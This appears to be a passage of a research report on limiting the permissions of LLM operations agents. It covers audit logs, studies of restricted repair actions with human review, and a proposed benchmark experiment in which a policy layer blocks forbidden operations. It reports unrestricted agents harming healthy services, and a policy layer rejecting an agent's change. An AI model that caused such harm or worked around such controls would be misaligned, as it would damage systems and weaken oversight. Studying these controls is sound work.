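Agents' own logs may be unsuitable for these measures. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps, which are needed to calculate hours of elevated access or revocation delay. The company should take its figures from the broker's records instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists preserving the audit trail among its criteria for judging limits.

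### Whether narrower permissions make agents less successful

An owner would also want to know how many repairs an agent fails to make because its permissions are too narrow. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this directly by giving the same operations agent the same faults with different credentials.

The closest study is *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* by Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), who limited the actions an agent could take. They caused each of five kinds of fault 100 times in a test social network and compared several ways of choosing a repair. One let a language model run any repair it wrote. Another limited the same model to five actions: restarting a service, draining it, redirecting traffic, limiting requests or restoring an earlier configuration. Their full system, GuardedAct, first simulated each of these actions and sent risky ones to a person.

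| | Faults repaired | Healthy services harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Any action | 64.0% | 25.6% |
| Five actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% |
| Five actions, with simulation and human review | 87.4% | 5.2% |

Limiting the model to five actions increased its success rate by 14 percentage points, possibly because it had fewer ways to make a fault worse. The result may not apply to faults that need a repair outside those five. A short list of actions also doesn't limit the credential held by the software that carries them out.

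The figures for human review deserve particular caution. People had to review 35% of the actions. Cai and colleagues report that removing only the review step cut repairs by 14 to 20 points, to roughly 67% to 73%. That is lower than the 78% for the version with neither review nor simulation, and they don't explain why removing one safeguard would reduce repairs more than removing both.

Read-only access seems to be enough for much diagnostic work. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested an agent that could read telemetry but change nothing, and the agent named the correct cause in all ten scenarios. About 9% of its requests for data failed, including two for accounts it had no credential to read. The study didn't repeat the scenarios with wider access. Engineers interviewed for the study trusted the agent's diagnoses more than its recommended repairs.

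Fu and colleagues varied access, from a few repair controls to permission to edit and rebuild a service. But each task had its own level of access, so comparing levels would also mean comparing different tasks.

Studies of other kinds of agent suggest that restricting an agent's rights interferes less with legitimate work when the restrictions are chosen carefully. In *SkillScope* (2026), removing risky actions outright prevented agents from completing many legitimate tasks, while finer restrictions kept all 249 tasks working. *PRISM* (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in success after cutting agents' access to tools, although its tests could have missed a small fall. The classifier in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* withheld a necessary permission in 27% of office tasks at its strictest setting and 16% at its loosest, but the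 loosest setting left more than twice as much unnecessary risk.

### How to build the missing test

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with most of the parts such a test needs. The benchmark runs a live application under constant traffic and injects faults on a schedule set by a numeric seed. Reusing the seed produces the same faults in the same order, so an experimenter can change only the agent's permissions between runs.

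The agent works through 19 tools, which range from reading logs to restarting, scaling and rolling back services or changing their code. A separate policy layer checks the target of each change and records any attempt at three forbidden operations, such as reading a protected secret. An experimenter could use that layer to compare four levels of access:

1. every tool on every service
2. every tool, but in only one zone at a time
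3. the same access through 20-minute leases
4. leases for restarting, scaling and rolling back only.

At each level, the experimenter would record the share of faults repaired, the changes made to unaffected services, and the traffic that failed or slowed down. The benchmark calculates all three from system records without using a language model as a judge.

The full benchmark is too hard for this purpose. It injects about 60 faults in an hour, and none of the ten methods tested repaired more than 2.4% of them on average, so narrower permissions could hardly make the results worse. In shorter runs with five faults, one of the same agents repaired half. Another benchmark, *SREGym* (2026), could also work, since agents on it repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they diagnosed correctly.

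The experimenter would need many runs, because results vary with the seed. One agent scored between 7.3 and 20.1 out of 100 on the same application with three different seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repairs from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, each level of access needs about this many faults:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The comparison would take 77 five-fault runs per level, or 308 in total. Tian and colleagues kept model costs below $8 per run, and at that rate all 308 runs would cost less than $2,500 in model fees. Faults within a run can affect one another, which raises the number of runs needed. Using the same seeds at every level lowers it.

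A refusal should count against the narrower permissions only if the refused action would have worked. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, the coding agent Claude Code tried two configuration changes that didn't help, and the policy layer then rejected a third that wouldn't have fixed the fault either. The agent reached the only repair that could, a rollback, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the rollback to take effect.
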